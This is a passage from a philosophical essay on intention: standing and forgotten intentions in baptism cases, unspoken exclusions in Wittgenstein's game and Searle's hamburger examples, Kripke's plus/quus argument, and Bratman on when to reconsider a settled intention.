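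Bartlett also rejects the idea that an occurrent state is the manifestation of a disposition. On this idea, the priest has a standing intention to baptise the baby, and his occurrent intention is whatever manifests it. But his pouring and speaking manifest it, and those are actions. We would have to add a further mental state between the standing intention and the pouring to find an occurrent intention, and nothing in the story calls for one. It is simpler to say that the intention he formed on the way to the font is now active. Sensations also pose a difficulty, because a stab of toothache is clearly occurrent, yet the sufferer need not have had a standing toothache that it manifests.

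If occurrent states are active ones, as Bartlett proposes, the distracted priest's intention is occurrent and the convert's is not. But if "active" referred to changes in the brain, we would have to examine the priest's brain to learn whether his intention is occurrent. The theologians didn't need to do that, because they asked whether the intention influenced what he did. This favours the causal reading of "active".

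The causal influence of an earlier act of will amounts to a virtual intention only if the act's continuing result lies in the person's own conduct or thinking. Delany says at one point that a virtual intention draws its force from an earlier act of will that continues in some result of it. If any lasting result were enough, the convert would have a virtual intention too, because his request in March put his name in the priest's diary and brought the priest to his bedside.

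Steward (2018), in a chapter also called *Occurrent States*, raises the more basic worry that it is hard to explain how something occurrent could be a state at all, on the most natural understanding of "occurrent". Occurrences happen and take time, whereas a state is something a person is in. In the priest's case, it may be enough to reply that the pouring is what happens, and his intention is a state he is in that keeps the pouring going. "Occurrent" would then describe what the state is doing without making it an event.

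The philosopher of action Alfred Mele (2018), in *Intenciones efectivas*, the Spanish edition of his *Effective Intentions*, says that an intention can be occurrent in two ways. It may be playing a suitable part in producing the action, or in producing things that lead to the action, such as finding out how to get somewhere. Or it may be conscious at the time, provided that it does not consist entirely in a disposition to have occurrent intentions. The attentive priest's intention is occurrent in both ways, and the distracted priest's only in the first. If someone lying in the bath remembers that he is going to phone a travel agent tomorrow, his intention is occurrent only in the second way.

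### Standing and forgotten intentions

Mele uses a trip to Corsica to show that people can intend to do something while they aren't thinking about it. He had told his father about the trip. A day later, after midnight, his father told Mele's sister that Mele intended to go. His father had not checked whether Mele was awake and thinking about Corsica, and may well have supposed that he was asleep, but the statement was still correct. Mele calls this a standing intention and analyses it as a disposition, of a certain kind, to have occurrent intentions.

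The convert's intention seems to be of this sort. If he woke up, he would presumably want to know whether he had missed the date, without deciding again. But an intention counts as habitual if it once existed and was never retracted. Suppose another man asked for baptism at twenty, moved away before the day, and never retracted the request. At sixty he doesn't remember it and has no inclination to be baptised. On Delany's definition he still seems to have a habitual intention, but the father in Mele's example would be wrong to tell anyone that such a man intends to seek baptism.

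In Mele's *Persisting intentions* (2007), Al is sweeping the kitchen when he sees a corkscrew on the counter and intends to put it in its drawer as soon as he has finished. By the time he has put the broom away, he knows he meant to do something but has forgotten what. He looks around and remembers within about a minute, without having seen the corkscrew. Mele asks whether the intention persisted throughout.

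For that minute the intention was not much use to Al. If a neighbour had called him outside, he might have gone and left the corkscrew where it was. But something kept him standing in the kitchen, and when he remembered the corkscrew, he did not have to weigh up whether to put it away. It would be strange to say that he both recalled an old intention and formed it afresh. The case suggests that an intention can survive when a person briefly cannot recall it, but leaves open how long that lapse can last.

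### Already there, or still to form

Philosophers have worked out a similar distinction more fully for belief. H. H. Price says in his Gifford Lectures that he had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though he had certainly not been thinking about it all that time. Robert Audi would say that Price held the belief dispositionally. In *Belief, faith, and acceptance*, Audi (2007) describes such beliefs as stored in memory and warns against treating occurrent and dispositional beliefs as two kinds of belief. They are two ways of holding a belief, so the same belief can come to mind and leave again.

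Audi's 1994 paper on the subject distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. Price would no doubt have agreed at once that Rome was founded before anyone invented the bicycle, though he had probably never thought so. He was disposed to believe it, because he was ready to form the belief when the question came up, but he had no such belief in memory to retrieve. To an observer, his two prompt answers would look alike.

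Where this line falls depends on how the mind stores beliefs. If it stores them somewhat like sentences, Price has no sentence about Rome and bicycles. If it stores them somewhat like a map or a timeline, putting Rome in the eighth century BC already puts it before the bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes this dispute and notes the worries that the map view attributes too many beliefs to people and the sentence view too few.

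The entry also mentions that one can say in a sentence that there are some lakes east of the mountain and leave their number and shape open, which is not easy to do on a map. Bratman's plan to take a cab or a bus is more like the sentence. So even if some beliefs work like maps, we should be slow to assume that a plan already contains an answer to every question someone might ask about it.

Audi's distinction, which he drew for belief, can be applied to intention to separate someone with a dispositional intention from someone merely disposed to intend. Mele's account of standing intentions covers the first case, but the words "a disposition to have occurrent intentions" would also fit the neighbour who would lend his ladder if anyone asked. The two cases therefore have to be distinguished by the particular kind of disposition involved. Audi might have had a short way of extending his distinction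 to intention, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his 1986 work among the analyses of intention as desire plus belief. On such an analysis, someone who had the desire but was only disposed to form the belief would, it seems, only be disposed to intend. Few philosophers still defend that analysis, so it is safer to look at what intentions do.

The planning theory suggests asking whether the person's state already guides her conduct and excludes options, or whether she would first have to form it. Before his accident, the convert had turned down weekend work after Easter and told his sister to keep the date free. If a friend had proposed a skiing trip for that weekend, he would have refused because of the baptism. The woman who never considered baptism would have gone. Both might have said yes to the priest if they had been awake when he came, but only the convert's answer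 would have explained how he was already living.

Neither is guiding any conduct while unconscious, so the test has to be applied to when they were awake or to what would happen if they woke. On waking, he would ask what day it was, while she would need someone to tell her what baptism is and would then decide. This still relies on claims about what people would do, but it uses them to find out how each would come to say yes. The speed of the answer is a poor guide to whether someone already had the intention, since Al needed a minute to recover one he had formed earlier.

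The test also has to concern what the state itself does, not just whether an option clashes with someone's plans, as the seven o'clock bus did with Bratman's. The traveller flying home on Sunday may have spent years paying a little more for direct trains and leaving dinners early to sleep in her own bed. If a settled aim of sleeping at home guided those choices, it is reasonable to say that she already intends to avoid a night in transit, even if she has never put it into words. But if she just happened to feel tired each time, she has not settled anything, and refusing the cheap ticket would be a new decision.

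### Cases in between

This test works best when a person's conduct is consistent. Eric Schwitzgebel, who has written mainly about belief, argues that it often isn't. He builds on Gilbert Ryle's view that to believe something is to be disposed to many different kinds of conduct. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* recounts Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and other people so without hesitation, agrees when they say it, and objects when they deny it. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) adds dispositions to feel and think in certain ways.

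A person may have some of these dispositions and lack others. Schwitzgebel describes someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. An earlier draft, Schwitzgebel (2008), concludes that it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equal or that she doesn't. More information about her would not help, because we may already know everything relevant.

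*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) discusses another of his examples, which is easier to adapt to intention. Ben learns that the bridge on his way to work is closed but keeps driving towards it. We can add that on the evening he heard about the closure, he decided to take the long way round and set his alarm half an hour earlier. In the morning he gets up with the alarm but heads for the bridge, so his decision has affected when he gets up but not his route. A theologian might say that while driving he has a habitual intention to go the long way, and that his driving is "habitual" in the looser sense Hervé mentions.

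Moore and Botterill reject Schwitzgebel's account of belief and are unconvinced by the advantage he claims for it. Those who think of beliefs as stored representations can say that Ben has the information but fails to retrieve it when he needs it. A similar reply works quite well for his intention. He made a decision on a particular evening, and when he notices where he is going he will curse and turn round, as people do when they have made a slip rather than changed their minds. So there is a fair case that he still intends to take the long way the whole time and is bad at carrying out that intention.

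The reply helps less when nobody can point to a decision. One such case would be a man who has gone to Mass with his wife for thirty years without being a Catholic. He keeps his Sundays free and once told his brother that he would probably get baptised in the end, but he has twice let the parish classes start without him. Now he is unconscious, and his wife has sent for a priest. He had done more towards baptism than the woman who never thought about it, but less than the convert, who asked for it. He passes the planning test in some respects and fails it in others.

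The priest must still either baptise the man or not. When the doubt is about a plain fact, Hervé's manual allows him to attach a condition, such as "if you are not baptised", which a parish register might settle. The condition "if you intended this" would be much riskier, because Hervé thinks a condition known only to God probably makes a sacrament invalid. And if Schwitzgebel's view holds for intentions as well as beliefs, there may be no further fact, even for God to know, about what this man intended.

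## An order to show the children a game: exclusions nobody thought of

The sailor who resolved to die with the sacraments had made a decision general enough to cover a fall from a ladder. People also seem to rule things out without any such decision. Wittgenstein gives an example in a note beside section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker says that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice games and ruled them out when he gave the order. Few people would say so. Yet the protest seems true, and it seems to concern what the speaker meant when he gave the order, not just how he feels afterward.

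The speaker's protest that he didn't mean dice would be trivially true if it meant only that he wasn't thinking of dice. But he wasn't thinking of hopscotch either, and he wouldn't have complained if he had come back to find the children playing it. So he can't just be reporting that dice were absent from his mind. He is treating dice as excluded and hopscotch as allowed, although he had considered neither.

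Wittgenstein discusses the idea that every familiar word carries a "corona" of lightly indicated uses, so the speaker might have had various children's games faintly in mind when he said "game." He replies that this would be true only of a person who had that experience, and that we communicate with other people without knowing whether they have it. Even a vivid picture would not help much. A picture of children sitting in a ring could also fit a game of dice, which the speaker meant to exclude, and it would not fit hopscotch.

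The word "game" doesn't exclude dice either. Wittgenstein compares chess, patience, ring-a-ring-a-roses and a child throwing a ball at a wall, and finds overlapping similarities but nothing common to them all. Nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept, though anyone can draw one for a special purpose. Any such boundary would almost certainly include gambling with dice.

A parent might have a personal policy of keeping the children away from gambling, and that policy would cover the dice just as the policy of one glass of wine covered the village supper. But suppose the speaker is a visiting uncle who has no views on bringing up children, and he tells the babysitter to show them a game because he is cooking and wants them out of the kitchen. He could make the same protest, and it would seem just as true.

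### A hamburger in a block of plastic

Some requests work in this way even when the words are fairly precise. In *Literal meaning* (Searle, 1978), the philosopher John Searle describes a customer who orders a hamburger and receives it inside a cubic yard of solid plastic, so hard that she would need a jackhammer to get at it. She said nothing about plastic, but Searle thinks the restaurant has not done what she asked, even though it gave her a hamburger.

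Searle later changed the order to steak with fried potatoes. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati 2002) quotes Searle's list of what the customer takes for granted. The staff will not deliver the steak to her house, encase it in concrete, or stuff it into her pockets. Her order is still fully literal, and she isn't hinting at any of these assumptions.

Searle explains such cases by conditions of satisfaction, his term for what has to happen for someone to carry out an order or fulfil an intention, or for a belief to be true. He holds that a sentence has such conditions only against a Background of capacities, practices and unstated assumptions. For example, someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone who is told to cut the cake and runs a lawnmower over it. Searle thinks "cut" has the same meaning in both orders, and that people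 understand what each one requires because they know how to deal with lawns and cakes.

The customer can't write every missing condition into her order. If she adds "and not encased in plastic", the cook can still set the hamburger in concrete, so she has to rule that out too, and the list has no end. Her new condition also needs a Background of its own. A takeaway hamburger in a closed plastic box is surrounded by plastic, but nobody would say that it breaks the condition. Recanati reports both difficulties as general features of Searle's examples. Indefinitely many assumptions lie behind any utterance, and we can't spell one out without relying on others.

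The customer is unlikely to hold this endless list as a set of beliefs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality* describes Searle's Background as skills that he thinks we can't reduce to rules and that don't function as representations. The customer knows how to sit at a table, eat a hamburger and pay for it. She doesn't need a belief about plastic to know this, any more than a cyclist needs a belief about each angle at which she might fall.

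### Part of the intention, or only its setting

Serving the customer's food in a block of plastic might be wrong because of something she intends, or only because of the setting in which she intends it, a world where nobody does this. A chess player's plan also has a setting. She assumes that the pieces won't melt, but it would be strange to call this assumption part of her plan.

Searle's words support treating the Background as the setting for a person's intentions. In a 1983 passage that Recanati quotes, he says that Background practices and assumptions are not part of the conditions of satisfaction of a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. He also thinks these states depend on the Background, just as sentences do. On this view, a customer who intended to get a hamburger but never spoke would need the same Background for her intention to have conditions of satisfaction.

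Recanati argues that an intention, unlike the meaning of a sentence, can't stay the same while what would satisfy it changes. "Cut the grass" means the same thing in a suburban garden as at a firm that sells lawns in strips, but obeying it requires mowing in the garden and slicing at the firm. A woman who intends to have her grass sliced, however, has a different intention from one who intends to have it mown. In Recanati's view Searle has already conceded this, since he also says that states such as intentions are the states they are only given their Background.

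This seems right, so the customer's intention excludes the plastic. Recanati says the unstated requirements on the steak are "clearly part of what is meant". But the practices that helped give her this intention need not be part of it. She requires a hamburger that she can eat at her table, but not that restaurants go on using plates. If that custom ended while her order was in the kitchen, a waiter who brought the hamburger on a roof tile would have done what she asked.

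It doesn't follow that she intended to avoid plastic. A hamburger a mile wide wouldn't satisfy her either, nor would one that arrived next Thursday. If each of these failures required its own intention, she would have walked in with countless intentions. It is simpler to credit her with one intention, to eat a hamburger here for lunch. It already guides her conduct, since she has moved her newspaper off the table and brought no tools. The block of plastic doesn't satisfy that intention, much as landing in Oslo wouldn't satisfy Bratman's intention to fly to San Francisco, and we don't suppose that he also had an intention about Oslo.

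The plastic is therefore a different sort of obstacle from Bratman's limousine, which was unacceptable only because he also planned to see his friend. The plastic conflicts with the customer's order itself rather than with some other plan that she could drop.

This works because we can easily say what the hamburger is for. Wittgenstein calls this the "point" of an order and warns that it is not always clear. A lamp is there to give light, and it is inessential that it also fills an empty corner, but he thinks the line between essential and inessential is often not sharp. The point of the uncle's order is harder to state than the point of the customer's. If he wanted to keep the children out of the kitchen for an hour, the dice worked well. They fail only if he wanted the children occupied in a way that adults ordinarily think fit for them, and he would not have put it like that. He relied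 on what adults know about dealing with children, just as the customer relied on what waiters know about serving food.

### Knowing that 1002 comes next

Arithmetic looks like a better place to study exclusions, because what fits an order to add two does not depend on anyone's taste. In section 185 of the *Investigations*, a pupil has learned to write out series of numbers, and his teacher has tested him up to 1000. When he is told to keep adding two beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil says he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand an order to add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, six up to 3000, and so on.

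Section 187 opens with a speaker protesting that when he gave the order, he already knew that the pupil ought to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein agrees, and adds that the speaker can also say he meant it. But he doubts that the speaker thought of that step, and even if he did, he didn't think of others, such as the step from 1866 to 1868. Wittgenstein takes "I already knew" to mean something like "If anyone had asked me, I would have answered 1002", and compares this to saying "If he had fallen into the water, I would have jumped in after him".

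Heal (1995), in *Wittgenstein and Dialogue*, argues that the *Investigations* is a dialogue, although it has no named characters and its punctuation is not a reliable guide to who is speaking. A second voice expresses thoughts that Wittgenstein had once found compelling. The protest about 1002 fits that voice. If so, Wittgenstein gives his own view in the reply. There he attacks a picture of how the teacher could have meant 1002, in which the teacher's mind flew ahead and took every step before the pupil wrote anything down, but he doesn't deny that the teacher meant it.

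A man who would have jumped into the river to save someone did not already intend to jump before anyone fell in. He was only disposed to form that intention, like the neighbour with the ladder. If the teacher were in the same position, he would have come to mean 1002 only when somebody asked. But Wittgenstein allows that the teacher meant it when he gave the order, so the comparison with the river does not show that meaning 1002 is just being ready to say it.

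The conditional can also be false while the teacher still means 1002. Suppose he was tired when he gave the order. If somebody had asked him what comes after 1000, he would have said "a thousand and four" and corrected himself a moment later. He meant 1002 throughout. Whatever makes such conditionals true, his meaning 1002 did not depend on the answer he would have given first.

Wittgenstein returns to the matter in section 692. He says it is correct for someone to claim that he meant a rule to apply in a certain way to a case he hadn't thought of, because meaning it is not thinking of it. One criterion he gives for judging whether a person did mean it is that the person had mastered a technique in arithmetic and had taught the series in the usual way. The tired teacher met this criterion before anyone questioned him. The man on the river bank may have had plenty of courage, but he was not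 already following a practice of jumping into this river.

The technique need not lie wholly within one person. When somebody says "Let's play a game of chess", Wittgenstein asks what connects her intention with all the rules of chess. He answers that the connection lies in the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it. Suppose a woman learned chess from her grandfather, and nobody ever told her that a player may not castle out of check. When she does so and her opponent objects, she takes the move back, because she meant to play chess. Her intention covered a rule she had never learned, since she intended to play the game that other people play. Bratman's mistake about the bus was different, because he intended to catch a plane and had no intention of following whatever timetable the bus company had printed.

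### 68 + 57

Wittgenstein remarks in passing that it would almost be more correct to say that the pupil needs a new decision at every step. Saul Kripke built an argument from such worries in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it as a challenge from a sceptic who concludes that there are no facts about what people mean.

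Suppose a schoolgirl has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks how she knows that her past use of "+" requires this answer. Perhaps she used to mean another function by "+", which Kripke calls quaddition, or quus. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines it as the function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

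| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 57 whole numbers from 0 to 56, which make 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums. If the girl has done every one correctly, all her answers fit both plus and quus. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, perhaps she should now answer 5.

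She can reply, plausibly, that she adds in columns. Eight and seven make fifteen, so she writes 5 and carries 1, and then six, five and one make twelve. She has done each step many times with small numbers. But the sceptic can treat her method as he treated her sign. Every time she told herself to add in columns, the numbers were below 57, so she may have meant "add in columns below 57, and otherwise write 5". Kripke imagines the same objection to someone who says that adding is counting two heaps together. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting until one of the heaps has 57 things in it.

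Kripke calls this hypothesis "absolutely wild", but he presses it because it is logically possible. If it is false, some fact about the girl should rule it out. The sceptic grants her perfect memory and access to all the facts about her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that picks out plus, he concludes that there isn't one. Then nothing made it true that she meant plus last week, and the same must hold for what she means today.

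She might point to a special feeling she has when she adds, or to a mental image. But neither contains instructions for 68 and 57, and any instructions we read into them could be instructions for quus. She might say that plus is the simpler hypothesis. Kripke answers that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about the facts, but the sceptic doubts that there is a fact for either hypothesis to describe.

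The argument applies to intentions as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to see Sartre's *No Exit* at a certain theatre on Wednesday. She fulfils the intention by going to the performance, not by staying at home to mark exams. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes this so, since everything in her mind on Tuesday would also fit some twisted alternative account of what she intends.

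Suppose the uncle had thought of dice and said "no gambling". He still would not have thought of a raffle, or of a bet on which snail reaches the wall first, and the sceptic could claim that by "gambling" he meant gambling on weekdays. Even when people think about something explicitly, there are always cases they have not pictured. So if people can intend only what they have considered, they can't have contentful thoughts even about the cases they have considered, because what they think has to apply to more than passed through their minds.

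### What dispositions leave out

The most likely candidate for the fact about the schoolgirl is a disposition. If somebody had asked her for 68 + 57 last week, she would have worked it out and said 125, and this was true of her then whether or not anyone asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems with this answer: finitude, systematic errors and the normative feature of meaning.

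Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic therefore redefines quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers small enough for her to add, and to give 5 for all other pairs. Everything she is disposed to say fits the new quus as well as it fits plus.

She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry when she is tired, and so answers that 68 + 57 is 115. We want to say that she meant plus and made a mistake. But if she means whatever function her answers follow, then she meant one that gives 115 for 68 and 57, and her answer was correct. The defender of dispositions can't set these answers aside as errors without first saying which function she meant, which is what her dispositions were supposed to determine.

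Kripke's third complaint is that we can learn from a disposition what the girl will say, but not what she ought to say. He writes that the relation of meaning and intention to future action is "normative, not descriptive". If she meant plus, her meaning justifies the answer 125, and she isn't just a device that happens to produce it.

Philosophers disagree about how much this complaint amounts to. Nearly all accept that meaning plus makes some answers correct and others incorrect. Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, among others, deny that correctness by itself tells anybody what to do, while Daniel Whiting defends the view that meaning does bring obligations and permissions. The uncle's order suggests that the weaker claim, about correctness alone, is enough here, because the babysitter can fail to do what he asked without doing wrong. If he had told her to lock the children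 in the shed, she would have been right to disobey him.

### Idealised dispositions, natural properties and irreducible meaning

Some philosophers try to repair the dispositional answer by idealising it. They say the schoolgirl means plus because she would give the sum if she had enough time, paper and memory, and made no slips. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would do then. If we enlarged her brain until it could hold numbers with billions of digits, she might go mad. We could stipulate that she would still carry out her intention to add, but then the account assumes what it has to explain.

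Jerry Fodor objected that this demand is too strict. Physicists use the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would happen if molecules had no volume, and it is unclear why psychologists should know more about enlarged brains. That seems a fair answer to the worry about long numbers. The worry about errors is harder to meet, because the defender has to describe, without mentioning what the girl means, conditions in which she would make no mistakes. Tiredness is easy to exclude, but almost any false belief, such as the belief that her teacher likes answers ending in 5, could lead her to a wrong answer in some circumstances.

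On David Lewis's view, what the girl meant depends partly on facts outside her. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, in that things which share them really resemble one another. The standard example is "green", which is more natural than the invented "grue", a word for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Lewis held that more natural properties are more eligible to be what people think and talk about. The girl's past answers fit both plus and quus, but plus is the better candidate because quus has an arbitrary break at 57, and this is part of what makes it true that she meant plus.

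Kripke's remark about simplicity doesn't apply to Lewis's account, because Lewis takes naturalness to help constitute the fact at issue, not to be evidence for it. The account also handles numbers too long for the girl to add, since a rule that departs from addition only for those numbers is as arbitrary as one that departs from it at 57. Anyone moved by Kripke's third complaint will be less satisfied, because the girl was supposed to have something that justifies her in answering 125, and she didn't consult the naturalness of addition or even know about it.

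Others say that the sceptic was wrong to want meaning explained in other terms. On their view, meaning plus is a state of its own kind and need not be describable in terms of answers, feelings or images. Kripke finds this mysterious, because a state of a finite mind would somehow have to cover infinitely many sums. But ordinary intentions are already like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Crispin Wright's observation that people can say what they mean or intend without inferring it, even though such states have to fit what they do "in situations so far unconsidered". The uncle doesn't review the evidence before telling the babysitter that he didn't mean dice. Treating intention as irreducible preserves people's authority about what they intend but doesn't explain it.

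According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorses neither the sceptic's argument nor the "sceptical solution" he develops on Wittgenstein's behalf. The solution is to give up the search for a fact about the girl and try to show that we may still talk about what she means without one. Roughly, other people may say that she means plus as long as her answers agree with theirs.

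Simpson (2013), in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*, denies that Wittgenstein was a sceptic. In Simpson's view, the sceptic assumes that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, and then points out that every interpretation allows others. Wittgenstein concludes in section 201 that it must be possible to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp when they obey the rule or go against it. Children acquire it by training. Adults show them what to do, encourage and correct them, and build on reactions they already have. This gives a child a background of things she takes for granted, without which nobody could teach her anything by pointing or explaining.

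### From the sum to the dice

Suppose the uncle has a headache and would have shouted at the children whatever they were playing. If the babysitter had taught them a clapping game, he would have told her to stop, but he could not truthfully have said that he hadn't meant that sort of game. He would have rejected a game that his order allowed. So his readiness to object to the dice doesn't by itself show that he meant to exclude them, just as the tired schoolgirl's readiness to say 115 doesn't show what she meant by "+".

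The babysitter's case differs from Kripke's sceptical problem. Once we grant that the girl means plus, 125 follows without anyone contributing anything more, and the only rivals are functions that a philosopher made up. But even if the uncle means by "game" exactly what everybody else means, a dice game is still a game, and an honest babysitter from abroad might have taught the children one in good faith. The exclusion has to come from what the uncle wanted the game for and what he took for granted about children, and nobody had stated a rule from which it follows.

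For this reason, not all the replies to Kripke help with the dice. Lewis's reply may even favor the wrong interpretation. If only naturalness counted, the uncle probably meant "game" rather than "game of the sort that adults around here think fit for children", which sounds as contrived as quus. Lewis can answer that an interpretation must also make sense of the person's conduct and wants. That is reasonable, but then the exclusion of dice rests on the uncle's wants and habits rather than on naturalness. Saying that his meaning is irreducible doesn't help much either. It lets us accept his protest about the dice, but it gives us no way of telling which other games he had excluded.

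Training and shared practice explain more. The uncle and the babysitter both grew up among people who teach children hopscotch and keep them away from betting, and neither had to form a view about it. This explains how he could rely on her without thinking of dice, and why he protests so quickly, although he would protest just as quickly if he were making up his mind on the spot.

But shared practice alone can't settle what he intended. Suppose he is a retired croupier from a family in which children learn to play dice for money before they can read. He never mentioned this to the babysitter. He comes out of the kitchen, sees the dice and sits down to join in. The neighbours would have told her that he couldn't have meant gambling, but she has done what he asked. Common practice is good evidence of what a speaker means, and a hearer who knows nothing else should go by it, but the speaker's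 intention depends on his own habits and expectations. We don't notice the difference in the hamburger case because no customer grew up with food served in blocks of plastic.

The uncle's upbringing also leaves some games undecided. Suppose the babysitter teaches the children to play snap for raisins. They are betting, in a way, but they can lose only raisins. The uncle hesitates, then says it's all right as long as they don't play for money. Wittgenstein says in section 76 that if someone drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not recognise it as one he had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one at all. The uncle could say the same about the boundary between playing for raisins and playing for money.

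Wittgenstein also asks whether a person who explains what he meant is reporting a connection or making one, and suggests that we might say both. He adds that even if the explanation only gives what the person would have answered at the time, it is still a statement about the past. That fits the uncle's protest about the dice, because his habits had ruled them out before he spoke. It fits his verdict on the raisins much less well. If he had said "I didn't mean that" about them too, the babysitter could fairly have replied that he hadn't meant anything about raisins until he saw them.

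## A theatre-goer who would have changed her mind: what a person would have intended

The uncle hadn't meant anything about playing for raisins, but the babysitter could still have asked what he would have said if he had thought of it. People often ask this about someone who has overlooked a matter, and the answer is often a good guide, but it can conflict with what the person actually intends. In an example from his 1992 paper on the stability of intention, Bratman has decided to go to the theatre rather than to a piano concert. As he approaches the theatre, he learns that he could hear a string quartet instead, an option he hadn't considered when he decided.

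Bratman doesn't say how the evening ends. Suppose a woman in his position reads about the quartet on a poster, keeps walking and takes her seat at the play. She intends to see the play, but she loves quartets, and if she had stopped to think for five minutes, she would have intended to hear the quartet and gone to the concert instead. The traveller who left overnight stops out of her message may have had no intention about them, in which case what she would have intended could only fill a gap. The theatre-goer does have an intention, and she can't carry it out and also be at the concert.

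### When thinking again is worth the cost

If she learned that her favourite actor had joined the cast, she would have one more reason to go and no reason to reconsider. If she learned that the theatre had burned down, she would have to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to see a play that she believes she can't see. The quartet offers an attractive alternative, but she could still see the play. Bratman calls news of this sort a prima facie trigger of reconsideration. More expensive theatre tickets would be another, provided she could still afford them.

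How she should respond to the trigger depends partly on whether reconsidering would change her mind. In what Bratman calls a wouldn't-change case, she would weigh up the quartet and still choose the play, while in a would-change case she would reasonably give up the play. Even then, reconsidering would take time and effort, because she has fitted other plans around the play, such as a table at the restaurant next door and a lift home with her sister. She would have to check the concert against these plans and work out how to get to the hall.

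Suppose the concert would be worth 15 euros more to her than the play, but reconsidering on the pavement would take time and trouble she values at 20 euros. She would change her mind if she reconsidered, but reconsidering isn't worth it. If the concert were worth 60 euros more, reconsidering would be worth it. These amounts are invented, and Bratman himself compares the benefits and drawbacks by how far they satisfy her rational desires.

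She can't tell which case she is in without doing some of the thinking she might want to avoid. So people mostly rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-term effects. Suppose she comes across a tempting alternative on ten evenings a year, stopping to think costs her 15 euros each time, and switching would gain her 40 euros on two of those evenings. If she always stopped, she would spend 150 euros to gain 80. If she never stopped, she would miss two better evenings but still do better over the year. Her friends will also find it easier to make plans with her if they know she sticks to hers. So it can be reasonable for her to walk past the poster even on one of the two evenings when switching would be better.

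Bratman makes an exception for cases where it is obvious to the theatre-goer that reconsidering would be worth it. Unless she has some reason to distrust her judgement, she then has to reconsider. Otherwise she would be guilty of something like what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a rule because it is generally useful, even when one can see that breaking it would do more good.

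Edward McClennen thinks a useful policy can bind a person even then. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you, and any payment will arrive before the time comes to drink. In McClennen's version, a machine also checks whether you are capable of carrying out your plan. He recommends being a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention, drinks the toxin and keeps the million. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it would plainly be silly to drink, so a rational person wouldn't drink and couldn't win the money.

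If Bratman is right, a person may be unable to have an intention that she knows she would drop as soon as she thought about it. The theatre-goer did not know this about her intention when she decided on the play. Bratman adds that McClennen's approach may suit someone designing an artificial planner, because the designer can choose strategies for their long-run results without having to defend each act to herself. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani discusses when such an agent ought to undo an earlier commitment.

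Others doubt that the theatre-goer's intention deserves this much protection. Davidson compared an intention about the future to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given the person's current beliefs, and saw no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Hinchman (2017) asks how she can rationally follow through on an intention she would abandon if she reconsidered, since one might expect her view at the time of acting to decide the matter. He criticises Bratman's and Holton's answers. In his own, a person who forms an intention expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story about herself in which that later self takes part.

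These philosophers disagree about why, or whether, she is right to go in. But even if Davidson's view left her no reason to stick to the play, it wouldn't follow that she intended to hear the quartet. Suppose a friend who knows her taste secretly swaps her theatre ticket for a concert ticket. He may give her a better evening, but he can't say he was only carrying out her intention.

### An "if" in the intention and an "if" about the person

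The friend could reply that she only ever intended to see the play if nothing better was on. In that case her intention was conditional, and he had noticed that the condition was not met.

Ferrero gives a reason to be careful with this reply. Ferrero thinks a conditional intention is in force from the start, unlike a conditional command, which Dorothy Edgington treats as commanding nothing until its condition comes true. Like the plan to take the bus if it rains, an intention to hear a quartet if one was playing would have given the theatre-goer a reason to check the listings, and not to buy a theatre ticket that she couldn't return. But she bought her ticket a week ago without checking any listings. This suggests that "if there had been a quartet, she would have gone" describes what she was like rather than what she had planned, though not conclusively, since Ferrero allows that some conditional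 intentions require no preparation.

A person can think the conditional thought without having the intention. In Ferrero's example from *Don Giovanni*, Donna Anna concludes at one point that if Giovanni killed her father, she will kill him, but she wants to sleep on such a serious decision. She has suspended her deliberation, so she has not yet formed a conditional intention. Likewise, the theatre-goer might have thought on Monday that she would probably choose a quartet over a play, without forming an intention to do so.

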